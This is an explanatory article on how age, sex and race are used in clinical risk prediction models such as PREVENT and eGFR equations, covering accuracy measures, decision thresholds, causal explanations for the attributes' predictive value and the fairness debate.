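# Age, sex and race in clinical risk prediction: accuracy gains and fairness objections

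## What is a clinical risk model, and where do age, sex and race enter it?

A clinical risk model is a formula or machine-learning system that turns a patient's data into a probability of a health outcome. Some models estimate the chance that a patient has a disease now, such as a urinary infection in a feverish child. Others estimate the chance that a healthy adult will develop one within five or ten years. Doctors use these estimates to choose tests and drugs, and hospitals use them to decide who gets a scarce organ or a place in a care program. The simplest models are point scores that a doctor can add up on paper, while the newest are AI systems that draw on hundreds of variables from the electronic record. Many models use the patient's age and sex, and a fair number have also used race or ethnicity. These attributes often make predictions more accurate, but critics object to using them,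 especially race.

### Building a model

The PREVENT equations, which the American Heart Association released in 2023, are a convenient example because the whole formula is public. They estimate an American adult's chance of a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure over the next ten years. Under the association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026), doctors use a version of them to decide who should take cholesterol-lowering drugs.

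The developers began with the records of about 3.3 million adults who had no cardiovascular disease, and set aside a similar number to test the model. Each person's record supplied the inputs (age, cholesterol, blood pressure, kidney function, diabetes, smoking and current medication) and a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Here the label was a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure, fatal or not. Because the label depends on what was recorded, a heart attack that no doctor diagnosed counts as no heart attack. A fitting procedure then chose a weight for each input to bring the predicted probabilities as close as possible to the recorded outcomes. To use the model, a doctor multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results to a constant to get a total x. The risk is eˣ / (1 + eˣ), which is always between 0 and 1.

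MDCalc, a website of medical calculators, prints all the weights. Take a woman whose readings all sit at the formula's reference values: systolic blood pressure 130, normal kidney function, unremarkable cholesterol, no diabetes, no smoking, no medication. Every term except the constant and age drops out, leaving

x = −3.308 + 0.794 × (age − 55) / 10

At age 50 this gives x = −3.705 and a risk of 2.4%. At age 70, the same readings give x = −2.117 and a risk of 10.7%. The 50-year-old woman would have a similar risk, 10.6%, if she smoked and had diabetes. Age also changes how much other inputs add to x. Diabetes adds 0.87 at age 55 but only 0.46 at age 70.

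The two women would get different advice. A systolic pressure of 130 is the bottom of the range for stage 1 hypertension. For that condition, the current American guideline sets a decision threshold of 7.5%, the predicted risk above which it recommends treatment. According to the American Heart Association's *PREVENT Equations Frequently Asked Questions*, the 70-year-old should start medication now, while the 50-year-old should first try three to six months of changes in diet and habits, and start medication only if her pressure stays high. In *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, Krishnan, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the calculation with average American risk factors instead of reference values, and found that a woman crosses 7.5% at 68 and a man at 63.

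### Four ways to measure a model

Most arguments about these models depend on four measures, which can be defined using a worked example from *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020). A model sorts 100 patients from each of two groups, A and B, into high-risk and low-risk categories. The disease is more common in group B.

| | Group A, ill | Group A, well | Group B, ill | Group B, well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
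| High-risk category | 16 | 16 | 24 | 14 |
| Low-risk category | 4 | 64 | 6 | 56 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 30 | 70 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the model flags as high-risk. It is 80% in both groups (16 of 20 in group A and 24 of 30 in group B). The false negative rate is the share of ill patients whom the model misses, here 20% in both groups.

The AUC, or C-statistic, is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Group A contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. In 1,024 of them, the ill patient is in the high-risk category and the well patient is in the low-risk one. In 64, the reverse is true. The remaining 512 pairs are ties, which count as half. The AUC is therefore (1,024 + 256) / 1,600 = 0.80. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. Statisticians also call this ranking ability "discrimination",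 which has nothing to do with unfair treatment, though the two meanings get confused in debates about fairness.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. In group A, 16 of the 32 high-risk patients (50%) and 4 of the 68 low-risk patients (6%) are ill, so a model that predicted 50% and 6% for them would be well calibrated. If it predicted 90% and 40%, its AUC would not change, because the ranking is the same, but its predictions would be far too high. Similarly, according to MDCalc, the cardiology model PREVENT ranks patients about as well as its predecessor, the 2013 Pooled Cohort Equations, but its estimates for the same patient are generally 40% to 50% lower and closer to the rates that doctors now observe.

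Calibration can also fail in only one group. In group B, 63% of the high-risk patients and 10% of the low-risk patients are ill, so reporting their risks as 50% and 6% understates them, even though sensitivity is the same in both groups. Paulus and Kent explain that when a disease is more common in one group than another, no imperfect model can have both equal error rates and equal calibration across the two. One critic can therefore correctly calculate that a model misses the same share of ill patients in each group and call it fair, while another correctly calculates that its percentages mean different things in each group and calls it unfair.

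### Where a threshold comes from

A probability does not settle what to do. Suppose that treating a patient who has the disease brings a benefit B, and that treating a patient who does not have it brings a cost C in side effects, discomfort and money. At a predicted risk p, the expected benefit of treating is p × B and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. The two are equal when

p = C / (B + C)

and that value of p is the rational decision threshold. Below it, treatment does more harm than good on average. Above it, the balance reverses.

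UTICalc, a calculator for urinary infections in feverish children under two, has unusually low thresholds. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) reports that they are a 2% risk for taking urine by catheter and a 5% risk for giving antibiotics once the urine results are in. By the formula, 2% is the right threshold if missing an infection is 49 times as bad as an unneeded catheter. About 95% of children with an infection exceed that threshold, as do about 65% of those without one. Among 1,000 feverish children of whom 70 are infected, roughly the rate in emergency departments, using the 2% threshold would miss three or four infections and lead to an uncomfortable procedure for about 600 uninfected children. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed infection is than an unneeded catheter,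 which is a judgment about harms that can't be read from data.

The formula also assumes p is right. If a model reports 2% for children whose true risk is 4%, some of them miss a test they should have had, even if the AUC is high. Calibration near the threshold is therefore very important for decisions. For the same reason, researchers developed net benefit, which puts the gains from a model's decisions and the harm of unnecessary interventions on one scale.

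Committees choose thresholds for a particular model. Under the Pooled Cohort Equations, "high" ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke began at 20%. Under PREVENT, which gives lower estimates, it begins at 10%. The American College of Cardiology's *Lower Sooner* (2026) sets a stricter cholesterol target for patients above that line than for those between 3% and 10%. According to MDCalc, no prospective study has yet tested which thresholds work best with PREVENT.

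### How an attribute gets in

The most direct way to include age, sex or race in a model is as an input with its own weight, like age in the formula above. Race has often been included this way. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) lists thirteen clinical tools that adjust for race or ethnicity. One, a heart-failure score that predicts death in hospital, adds three points for any patient not recorded as Black. Another, which estimates the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a cesarean, subtracted 0.67 from the total for a Black woman and 0.68 for a Hispanic woman. By comparison, it added 0.89 for an earlier vaginal delivery. Models are called race-aware if they take race or ethnicity as an input and race-unaware if they do not.

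Developers can also fit a separate model to each group, which lets every weight differ. PREVENT has one set of equations for women and another for men. Smoking has a weight of 0.54 in the women's equations and 0.44 in the men's. At age 50 with the reference readings, a man has a predicted risk of 3.2% and a woman 2.4%. The Pooled Cohort Equations had four versions, for Black and White women and men. Splitting the data leaves fewer people to fit each equation. The one for White women was based on 11,240 people and the one for Black men on 1,647. Rountree, Lin and colleagues found in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* that, among 17 much-cited models of cardiovascular risk in the general population, five had separate versions by sex and eleven used sex as an input. None had separate versions by race, although four of the five studies with patients of several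 races used race as an input.

An attribute can also alter a test result before any risk model receives it. A spirometer measures how much air a patient can blow out, and the doctor compares the reading with the value expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. American spirometers have also lowered the expected value by 10% to 15% for patients recorded as Black and by 4% to 6% for patients recorded as Asian, which makes the same reading look healthier. Laboratories rarely measure kidney function directly. They calculate an estimate, the eGFR, from the level of creatinine (a waste product) in the blood together with age, sex and, for many years, race. One widely used equation multiplied the result by 1.21 for Black patients, so a creatinine level that gave a White patient an eGFR of 50 gave a Black patient of the same age and sex 60.5, which is above the usual cutoff of 60 for chronic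 kidney disease. Since eGFR is an input to PREVENT, age and sex enter that model both directly and through eGFR. Race would also have entered through eGFR if the developers had not chosen a race-free equation.

A model can also be the same for everyone while the rule for acting on it varies, as guidelines routinely do with age. The 2019 American prevention guideline recommended calculating ten-year risk for adults aged 40 to 75, but only checking individual risk factors every four to six years for those aged 20 to 39. Group-specific thresholds are also the obvious way to get equal sensitivity in two groups with different rates of disease, because a single threshold on a well-calibrated model will not produce it.

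Finally, an attribute can enter a model through a proxy, an input that correlates with it, even if nobody included the attribute itself. PREVENT has an optional input for the social deprivation of the patient's ZIP code, which carries some information about race because American neighborhoods differ in racial makeup. A large medical record contains many proxies.

### Shared decisions and rationing

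How much this matters depends on the decision the model supports. In shared decision-making, a doctor and a patient decide together what is best for that individual patient. Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, in *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*, give the example of a man with a raised result on a prostate blood test who is considering a biopsy. He wants an accurate risk estimate, because one that is too high may lead to a needless biopsy and one that is too low may lead to a missed cancer.

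Rationing divides a scarce resource among patients who could all benefit, such as donor kidneys or, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, antiviral drugs. Each patient wants a number that moves them up the queue, whether or not it is accurate, and one patient's gain is another's loss. An accurate model helps a hospital get the most health out of a limited supply, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting shares are fair. Paulus and Kent add a group of decisions in which the prediction triggers something unwelcome, such as quarantine or involuntary commitment, so everybody would prefer a low score. The same number can be used for both treatment and rationing, as when the eGFR that guides a patient's ordinary care also helps determine when that patient can join the waiting list for a transplant.

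Age, sex and race are also protected characteristics, meaning that the law restricts unequal treatment based on them. For American health care, the main list is in Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which covers race, color, national origin, sex, age and disability, but not smoking or cholesterol.

### From Framingham to 2020

Early heart risk scores included age and sex. The best known, the Framingham Risk Score, predicted coronary heart disease from a few measurements. Khan, Coresh and colleagues (2023) note in *Novel Prediction Equations for Absolute Risk Assessment of Total Cardiovascular Disease* that its data came entirely from White people in a limited area. The Pooled Cohort Equations of 2013 were partly a remedy for this, adding data from Black adults and using separate equations for them.

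At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Examining the History, Consequences, and Effects of Race-Based Clinical Algorithms* (2023), the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts traced the practice of adjusting tests for race to Samuel Cartwright, a physician who in 1851 used spirometer readings to argue that Black people had innately weaker lungs and that slavery was good for their health.

Organized opposition to the modern adjustments started with kidney function. In March 2017 Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston stopped adjusting eGFR for race, after a campaign by medical students who included Darshali Vyas. According to the medical news site MDedge, this is widely regarded as the first such change by an institution. The University of Washington's health system followed on June 1, 2020. On June 17 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the paper by Vyas and colleagues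 online, with its table of thirteen tools from eight branches of medicine. A dispute that had involved kidney specialists and a few hospitals then became a public one about clinical algorithms in general. Mass General Brigham dropped the kidney adjustment later that month. By October a congressional committee was collecting evidence on the misuse of race data in medicine, and the American Psychiatric Association (2020) cited the paper in its reply. Hospitals were slower to change. In ACP Hospitalist's *Correcting medicine's use of race* (2021), David Jones, one of the paper's three authors, estimated that all but about six of the country's thousands of hospitals would still apply the race adjustment to Barack Obama.

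## Why would age, sex or race tell a model something the rest of the record does not?

PREVENT gives a 70-year-old woman more than four times the risk of a 50-year-old woman with identical readings. Age itself doesn't block arteries, so the extra 20 years must stand for something that cholesterol, blood pressure and the other inputs leave out. Sex and race raise the same question of what they stand for, and the answer varies with the attribute and the disease. This matters in practice because if an attribute stands for something a clinic can measure, the measurement may be able to replace it.

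### Diseases that become more common with age

The meaning of a test result depends on how common the disease is among people like the patient. Take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity (the share of well people who test negative). Bayes' rule gives the risk after a positive result:

risk = (0.9 × prevalence) / (0.9 × prevalence + 0.1 × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose that 1% of 50-year-olds have the disease. Among 1,000 of them, 9 of the 10 who are ill and 99 of the 990 who are well test positive, so a positive result means a risk of 9 in 108, or about 8%. If 10% of 75-year-olds have the disease, then among 1,000 of them, 90 of the 100 who are ill and 90 of the 900 who are well test positive, and the same result means a risk of 50%. After a negative result, the risk is 0.1% at 50 and 1.2% at 75. A model that used only the test result would give both age groups the same risk for the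 same result, which would be too high for the younger people and too low for the older ones.

A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 at any age, and only the starting odds change with age. Most risk models add up their inputs on a log-odds scale, where an age term can add the 2.4 that separates a prevalence of 10% from one of 1%, whatever the test result.

These figures are close to real ones. According to *Alzheimer's Disease in the Era of Geroscience*, a 2025 guideline from the Alzheimer's Association sets a minimum of 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity for any blood test that replaces a brain scan or a spinal fluid test. The guideline covers only patients with objective cognitive impairment in specialist care, where the disease is common. Age matters less once a doctor has examined the patient. *Cut‐points and gray zones*, which discusses the same tests, explains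 that prevalence sets the starting probability and symptoms and history then refine it, so even a patient in a memory clinic can have a low probability before the blood test.

Sex can also affect how common a condition is. *When Do We Really Need Coronary Calcium Scoring* reports on calcium deposits in the heart's arteries, measured by CT, in patients due for a more detailed scan. The chance of a very high calcium score (800 or more) was at most 3% in men under 61 and in women under 79. Age alone predicted such a score with an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.65 for the number of risk factors.

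Researchers can check whether age matters only through prevalence by comparing a test's sensitivity and specificity in younger and older patients. If these match, a single age term is enough. If they differ, age also changes what the test result means, and the model needs a second term that combines age with the result. Models that use the Alzheimer's blood tests may need both terms, since age, like kidney disease and body composition, can alter how those tests are interpreted.

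### Age as a measure of past exposure

Arteries accumulate damage over decades, but a cholesterol reading describes only one day. *Long-term moderately elevated LDL-cholesterol and blood pressure* estimated that sixteen years at a moderate level of LDL, the form of cholesterol that builds up in artery walls, carried about the same risk of heart disease as eight years at a low level followed by eight at a high one, or twelve at a low level followed by four at a very high one. At the end of those sixteen years, people with these three histories would have different LDL readings but, if the estimate is right, about the same risk. *Association between systolic blood pressure and low-density lipoprotein cholesterol* used genetic variants that raise blood pressure or LDL as a natural experiment and found that levels up to the age of 55 affected later heart disease regardless of later levels.

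Few medical records contain 30 years of blood pressure readings. Age is a rough substitute for them, because a 70-year-old has probably had high blood pressure for longer than a younger person with the same reading today. If this explanation is right, age should get less weight in a model that also includes a direct measure of the damage from high blood pressure.

Much of what age contributes to a heart disease model seems to be information about the arteries. In *Arterial age as a function of coronary artery calcium*, McClelland and colleagues followed 6,814 Americans without heart disease for an average of four years. They converted each person's calcium score into an "arterial age", the age that carries the same estimated risk, so a 55-year-old with a lot of calcium might have an arterial age of 65. When a model included both actual and arterial age, only arterial age was statistically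 significant. Few healthy people have heart attacks within four years, so the study could have missed a modest remaining effect of age, and the result applies only to heart disease.

Age is also only a rough guide to that information. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of research for doctors, reports that detectable calcium became much more common with age in every demographic group in the same cohort. But *Coronary artery calcium as a measure of biologic age* (2006) reports a correlation of only 0.32 between age and calcium in 10,377 people without symptoms, so age accounted for about a tenth of the variation. Its prediction model subtracted ten years from the age of people over 70 with almost no calcium, whereas a model without the scan treats them as typical for their age.

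### The same reading in different bodies

Creatinine comes from muscle, and the kidneys remove it from the blood, so a high level can mean weak kidneys or a lot of muscle. A frail woman of 80 and a muscular man of 25 can have the same creatinine level and very different kidney function. *Creatinine- versus cystatin C-based renal function assessment in the Northern Manhattan Study* notes that anything that affects body composition, including age, sex and race, makes creatinine less reliable as a measure of kidney function. The age and sex terms in kidney equations correct for this on average.

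To test whether a marker differs between groups even when the quantity it estimates does not, researchers can measure that quantity directly and compare the marker among people who have the same true value. Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, did this for race in 1,248 American adults with chronic kidney disease, measuring kidney function by how fast the kidneys cleared an injected tracer. Among people of the same age, sex and measured kidney function, Black participants had creatinine levels 10.7% higher than the others. An equation without race therefore underestimated Black participants' kidney function by a median of 4.0 points on the eGFR scale, compared with 1.1 when race was included. Cystatin C, another substance that the kidneys filter from the blood, differed by only 0.03% between the groups, so the problem was specific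 to creatinine.

For years the usual explanation for the creatinine gap was that Black people have more muscle. Hsu and colleagues found that, at the same creatinine, age and sex, measured kidney function was 12.8% higher in Black participants. Accounting for body measurements and the amount of creatinine in the urine reduced the difference only to 8.7%. Diet did not explain the gap either, since Black participants reported eating less protein. However, *Estimated glomerular filtration rate equations in people of self-reported black ethnicity* cites an analysis of the same cohort in which accounting for body composition cut the race adjustment from 20% to 3.3%, so how much of the gap muscle explains depends heavily on the equation and measurements used.

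A newer candidate explanation is GATM, a gene for an enzyme that the body uses to make creatine, which muscle breaks down into creatinine. Sharma, Astore and colleagues (2025), in *African ancestry-enriched variants in the GATM gene*, studied 18,979 Americans of mixed African and European ancestry who had no diagnosis of kidney disease. Creatinine rose with the share of African ancestry. The variant with the strongest genetic signal lay next to GATM and has a frequency of 41% in people of African ancestry and 0.1% in people of European ancestry. When the researchers added ten variants to the model, the coefficient for African ancestry fell from 0.09 to 0.01 and was no longer significant. At a frequency of 41%, about a third of people with African ancestry would carry no copy of the leading variant, yet the old race adjustment raised all their estimates by the same percentage.

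Lung function has a similar problem, because height is a poor guide to chest size. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (Shah, Diao and colleagues, 2025) used data on 159,893 adults in Britain and the United States who had never smoked and had no lung disease. At the same age and sex, Black adults could blow out 871 milliliters less air than White adults in the British data and 687 less in the American data. Standing height accounted for 17% of the gap in the British data and 5% in the American. Sitting height, which is closer to torso length, accounted for a further 8% and 26%. Together, the two measures left at least two-thirds of the gap unexplained in both countries.

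### Race as a stand-in for social conditions

Ladin and colleagues start from the premise that race has no direct biological effect on health. It affects health through racism, and it correlates with causes that medical records capture poorly, such as poverty, environment, culture and, in some cases, genetic ancestry. Including race in a model can therefore improve a prediction even if race itself does not cause the outcome.

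Race can be a proxy for risk factors missing from the record, and Coots, Linn and colleagues give two examples in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*. Black men have the highest rate of lung cancer of any group of American men, which researchers attribute to differences in access to care and exposure to carcinogens. Most records contain neither, so lung cancer models use race in their place. The race and ethnicity terms in the calculator for vaginal birth after a cesarean probably captured a mix of income, education, access to care and unrecorded clinical factors.

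National survey data provide the best evidence that social conditions can account for a racial gap. *Social determinants of health and premature death among adults in the USA* (Bundy, Mills and colleagues, 2023) followed 48,170 adults, of whom 3,194 died before 75. Black adults died early at 1.59 times the rate of White adults of the same age and gender. Adjusting for eight social measures, including income, employment, education, insurance and food security, reduced the ratio to 1.00. Income made the largest contribution (24%), followed by insurance (19%) and living without a partner (18%).

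Clinical measurements explain much less of the gap. In *Disparities in cardiovascular disease in black and white Americans*, Mousavi and Batty (2025) analyzed 50,065 people from the same surveys. Black adults died of cardiovascular disease at 1.51 times the White rate overall, 1.58 times among people with normal blood pressure, and 2.94 times among people whom the Framingham score classed as low-risk. A model with only clinical inputs would probably underestimate Black patients' risk in such a population. The ratio was close to 1 among people with one or two of five social advantages, such as a job or some college education, but 1.31 among those with three or more. These results don't clearly support the paper's conclusion that the gap largely disappears in favorable circumstances, because people with one or two advantages are not especially well off, and the uncertainty interval for those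 with three or more, 0.81 to 2.12, is too wide to settle the matter.

Social causes are harder to find in the lung data. Shah and colleagues found that household smoke and fine-particle pollution were associated with smaller lung volumes, as expected, but accounted for almost none of the racial gap. Social measures such as income, education and immigration status accounted for 6% to 8% of the gap in Britain and 10% to 38% in the United States when the analysis left out body measurements, but very little when it included them.

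### Records that are less accurate for one group

Race can also improve a model when another input is less reliable for some patients than for others. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied this with family history of colorectal cancer, which is routinely used to decide who needs screening. Their 77,836 participants were aged 40 to 74, 69% of them Black and the rest White, and came mainly from community health centers in twelve southeastern states. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know (7.2% against 4.4%), although slightly more of them developed colorectal cancer over the next ten years (1.5% against 1.3%).

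A reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.74 among White participants and by 0.98 among Black participants, so it carried almost no information about risk for the Black participants. The researchers fitted two models with the inputs of a colorectal cancer tool from the National Institutes of Health. The race-unaware model gave family history a single odds ratio of 1.26, which was too low for White participants and too high for Black participants. The race-aware model, which had terms for race and for the combination of race and family history, gave family history an odds ratio of 1.80 for White participants and 1.02 for Black participants. Among participants without a reported family history, it gave Black participants 1.38 times the odds of White participants.

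The race-unaware model underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants, while the race-aware model was better calibrated for both. Including race raised the share of Black participants in the half of the cohort with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%, so in this case using race would send more Black patients to screening.

Zink and colleagues attribute much of this to underreporting of family history among Black participants. The result held when they adjusted for income, education and insurance, and when they changed the coding of "don't know" and the definition of a cancer case. But missing reports alone can't explain a drop in the odds ratio from 1.74 to 0.98. Suppose 84 in every 1,000 people have a family history, the rate White participants reported, and 25 of them don't mention it. Those 25 would be among the 941 people recorded as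 having none and would raise that group's average risk by only 2%, which would lower the odds ratio to about 1.71. For the association to vanish, many of the positive reports would also have to be wrong, for instance because people confused one cancer with another, or family history would have to matter less among Black participants for some other reason. Nobody checked the reports against relatives' medical records. The race-aware model predicts better in either case, but the study is stronger evidence that reported family history predicts cancer differently in the two groups than that underreporting is the reason.

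Race can also help a model because of errors in the label. If doctors miss a disease more often in one racial group, race will help predict who is diagnosed, even if it does not help predict who has the disease.

### Why a large coefficient can barely change the AUC

In the same study, adding race raised the overall AUC from 0.606 to 0.613, a small gain for a term that multiplies the odds by 1.38. The gain is small because AUC measures only ranking. A race term adds the same amount to the score of everyone in a group, so it can't change the order of two people of the same race. Based on the study's numbers, nearly 60% of the pairs of one person with cancer and one without were of the same race. In the other pairs, the term changes the order only when the two people's risks were already close, and some of those changes are in the wrong direction.

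A rough calculation shows that one yes-or-no attribute does little to separate ill people from healthy people. If 69% of healthy people have an attribute that multiplies the odds of disease by 1.38, then about 75% of ill people have it. Used alone, it gives an AUC of 0.53, which is 0.5 plus half the difference between those shares. Age can change the ranking much more because it takes many values. In PREVENT's formula for women with reference readings, each decade multiplies the odds by 2.2, so the odds at 75 are 16 times those at 40.

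A small change in AUC can still matter for a patient. Odds 1.38 times as high raise a 2% risk to 2.7%, which could cross a decision threshold. This is a matter of calibration, which AUC does not measure. Ladin and colleagues warn that removing race will usually have little effect on a model's overall performance, even if the predictions for a smaller group become badly wrong, and they recommend checking calibration separately in each group.

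### What a shrinking coefficient can and cannot show

In several of these studies, the researchers fitted a model with the attribute, refitted it with a measured cause added, and compared the attribute's coefficients in the two models. If the coefficient falls to about zero, the attribute adds little or nothing in those data beyond what the new input supplies. This check is useful, but it's easy to read too much into it.

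A race coefficient that doesn't shrink after adjustment is weak evidence of innate difference, because the researchers may have adjusted for the wrong things. Shah and colleagues measured people's current income and smoke exposure, but lungs grow in childhood and adolescence. They add that body measurements may reflect the conditions in which a person grew up, so sitting height may be partly a social measure. Their cohort also excluded anyone with lung disease, which left out the people pollution had harmed most.

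A coefficient can shrink even when the variables added to the model are not causes. In the study by Bundy and colleagues, unemployment was associated with twice the rate of early death, but illness also makes people lose their jobs. The study counted government insurance as a disadvantage, and some Americans have it because they are too ill to work. Sharma and colleagues chose their ten variants because they were linked to creatinine and more common with African ancestry, then tested them on the same people, so the selection itself produced some of the shrinkage. GATM's known role in making creatine is a better reason to believe their result.

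Adding causes to a model can also widen a gap between groups. Hispanic adults in the survey data died early at 0.84 times the White rate, and the ratio fell to 0.50 after Bundy and colleagues added the social measures. Poverty had partly offset an advantage that the study didn't explain. A coefficient near zero may therefore reflect two large effects that cancel out.

Ladin and colleagues caution against reading a risk model's coefficients as causal effects, and note that a valid model can even give an input the opposite sign from its true effect. Prediction requires only that the correlations hold in the patients the model is applied to, but that is a demanding requirement for any proxy. In the British lung data, adding immigration status to body measurements cut the average error for Black adults from 0.65 to 0.51 liters. When Shah and colleagues applied the same equation to the American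 data, the error for Black adults did not improve, and the error for Hispanic adults rose from 0.38 to 0.55 liters.

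## How much accuracy do age and sex add?

For heart disease and stroke, age alone ranks people almost as well as a full risk score. Wald, Simmonds and Morris (2011) found this in *Screening for Future Cardiovascular Disease Using Age Alone* by simulating 500,000 people aged 0 to 89, with blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and diabetes typical of their age and sex in England and Wales. They calculated each person's yearly risk with the Framingham equations, then used random draws based on that risk to determine who had a first heart attack or stroke over the next ten years.

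The researchers then compared two ways of choosing whom to treat with preventive drugs. Treating everyone from the age of 55 reached 86% of the people who would have had a first heart attack or stroke, and 24% of those who would not. Calculating a Framingham score every five years from the age of 40, and treating everyone above a set risk, also reached 86% of the people who would have had one, and 21% of those who would not. The AUC was 0.89 for age and 0.90 for the Framingham score. Age costs nothing to measure, so the age rule was slightly cheaper, at £2,000 per year of life gained free of cardiovascular disease, compared with £2,200.

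Those AUCs are high partly because the simulated population included children, whom any method would rank below older adults. Among people aged 40 to 89, the AUC was 0.79 for age and 0.83 for the five-yearly score. The simulation also favoured the Framingham score, because the score's own equations determined who fell ill. But it assumed that high blood pressure, high cholesterol and diabetes occur independently among people of the same age and sex. If they cluster in the same people, measuring them separates high-risk from low-risk people better than the simulation suggests.

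### Dividing the credit between inputs

In *Quantifying Importance of Major Risk Factors for Coronary Heart Disease*, Pencina, Navar and colleagues (2018) pooled four American cohorts, with 22,626 people aged 45 to 84 without cardiovascular disease, and followed them for ten years. Age, sex and race together accounted for 63% to 80% of the full model's performance, depending on the measure. Adding blood pressure to a model that already had all the other factors raised the C-statistic from 0.721 to 0.734, and cholesterol, diabetes and smoking each added less than that.

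These shares add up to more than 100%, because blood pressure alone achieved more than half of the full model's performance on the C-statistic. Blood pressure rises with age, so the two inputs carry some of the same information, and whichever enters the model first is credited with it. The 63% to 80% is therefore the share of performance a doctor would have from age, sex and race before measuring anything, and removing them from the full model would lower its performance by less than that. Because this range combines three attributes, a study of women only gives a cleaner figure for age. In *Validation of a risk prediction tool for coronary heart disease*, researchers sorted 55,802 American nurses into categories of relative risk, which gave a C-statistic of 0.62. Adjusting for age raised it to 0.71.

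An input that adds little to the C-statistic can still be an important cause of disease. Pencina and colleagues estimated that getting everyone's systolic blood pressure below 130 mm Hg would lower the average ten-year risk of coronary heart disease from 10.7% to 7.0%.

### Ranking people of the same age

An AUC calculated across all ages overstates how well a model can tell apart two people of the same age. Take 100 people aged 50, of whom 2 will fall ill, and 100 people aged 70, of whom 20 will. Suppose a model uses nothing but age. There are 22 × 178 = 3,916 pairs of one person who falls ill and one who stays well:

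- In 1,960 pairs, the ill person is 70 and the well person is 50, so the model ranks them correctly.
- In 160 pairs, the ill person is 50 and the well person is 70, so the model ranks them wrongly.
- In 1,796 pairs, both people are the same age, and the model can only tie them.

The AUC is (1,960 + 898) / 3,916 = 0.73, although the model can't distinguish between people of the same age. If we add clinical measurements that rank pairs of people of the same age correctly 65% of the time, and age still decides the other pairs, the AUC rises to 0.80, but the AUC among 70-year-olds is only 0.65.

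Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, prove that the overall C-statistic is a weighted average of ranking accuracy within groups and between them. The wider the range of ages in a study, the more pairs of patients a model can rank correctly by age. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* cites an analysis of a heart disease model across several cohorts, in which the C-statistic rose by about 0.05 for each five-year increase in the standard deviation of age.

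A model's AUC can depend heavily on the age range of the people it is tested on. Yáñez-Sepúlveda, Becerra-Patiño and colleagues (2026), in *Age, Sex, and Waist-to-Height Ratio*, trained a model to recognize high blood pressure in a Chilean health survey without blood pressure readings. The AUC was 0.89 across all participants, who were 15 or older, but between 0.74 and 0.76 within each of three age bands. The AUCs of two models are therefore comparable only if researchers tested both on the same people. In the American cohort of *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health*, leaving out people under 40 lowered PREVENT's AUC from 0.77 to 0.73 and that of the older Pooled Cohort Equations from 0.71 to 0.67. PREVENT stayed 0.06 ahead, but comparing its AUC without the under-40s to the older model's AUC with them would have shown a gap of only 0.02.

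Models also tend to rank people by risk less accurately among older people than among younger ones. In the cohorts that Pencina and colleagues studied, the C-statistic fell from 0.75 at ages 45 to 54 to 0.62 at ages 75 to 84. Each band covered ten years, so a narrower age range can't explain the drop. Most risk factors had weaker associations with heart disease in older people. The diabetes model in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) had an AUC of 0.74 in people under 40 and 0.61 in people aged 60 and over, the group in which diabetes is most common.

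Kaur, Hughes and colleagues (2023), in *Race, Sex and Age Disparities in the Performance of ECG Deep Learning*, trained a neural network to predict heart failure within five years from electrocardiograms (ECGs), using records from 290,252 patients at Stanford. Its AUC was 0.80 for patients up to 40 and 0.66 for those over 80. Adding age, sex, race and ethnicity as inputs did not shrink the gaps between groups. Age does little to rank patients who are all over 80, so improving accuracy in that group would take information that distinguishes them from one another.

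### Taking age and sex out of machine-learning models

The direct way to measure what an attribute adds is to retrain the model without it, which researchers call an ablation. In the Chilean survey, removing age from the 54 inputs lowered the AUC from 0.891 to 0.864. A model with only age, sex and waist-to-height ratio reached 0.882, so removing the other 51 inputs lowered the AUC less than removing age did. Age probably adds more than 0.027, because one of the remaining inputs was eGFR, an estimate of kidney function that the researchers had calculated with an equation that includes age. eGFR was the second most influential input after age, so some of the age information stayed in the model.

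Age and sex add much less when the other inputs show the disease directly. In *Deep learning-based prediction of cervical canal stenosis from mid-sagittal T2-weighted MRI*, a model that detected narrowing of the spinal canal in the neck from MRI scans had an AUC of 0.95 both with and without age and sex, even though the patients with narrowing differed from the others in both.

A long series of measurements can also substitute for age. A model in *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) predicted complications from cancer patients' blood tests over time. On patients from the same source as the training data, removing age and sex raised the median AUC of 0.740 by 0.002. On MIMIC-IV, a separate hospital database where the model did worse (0.642), removing them lowered the AUC by 0.023. One explanation is that blood test patterns tied to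 age carry over poorly to a new hospital, whereas age means the same thing everywhere, but the evidence for this is thin. In a third group of patients, removing sex alone lowered the AUC by 0.029 but removing both lowered it by only 0.019, so some of these differences are probably noise.

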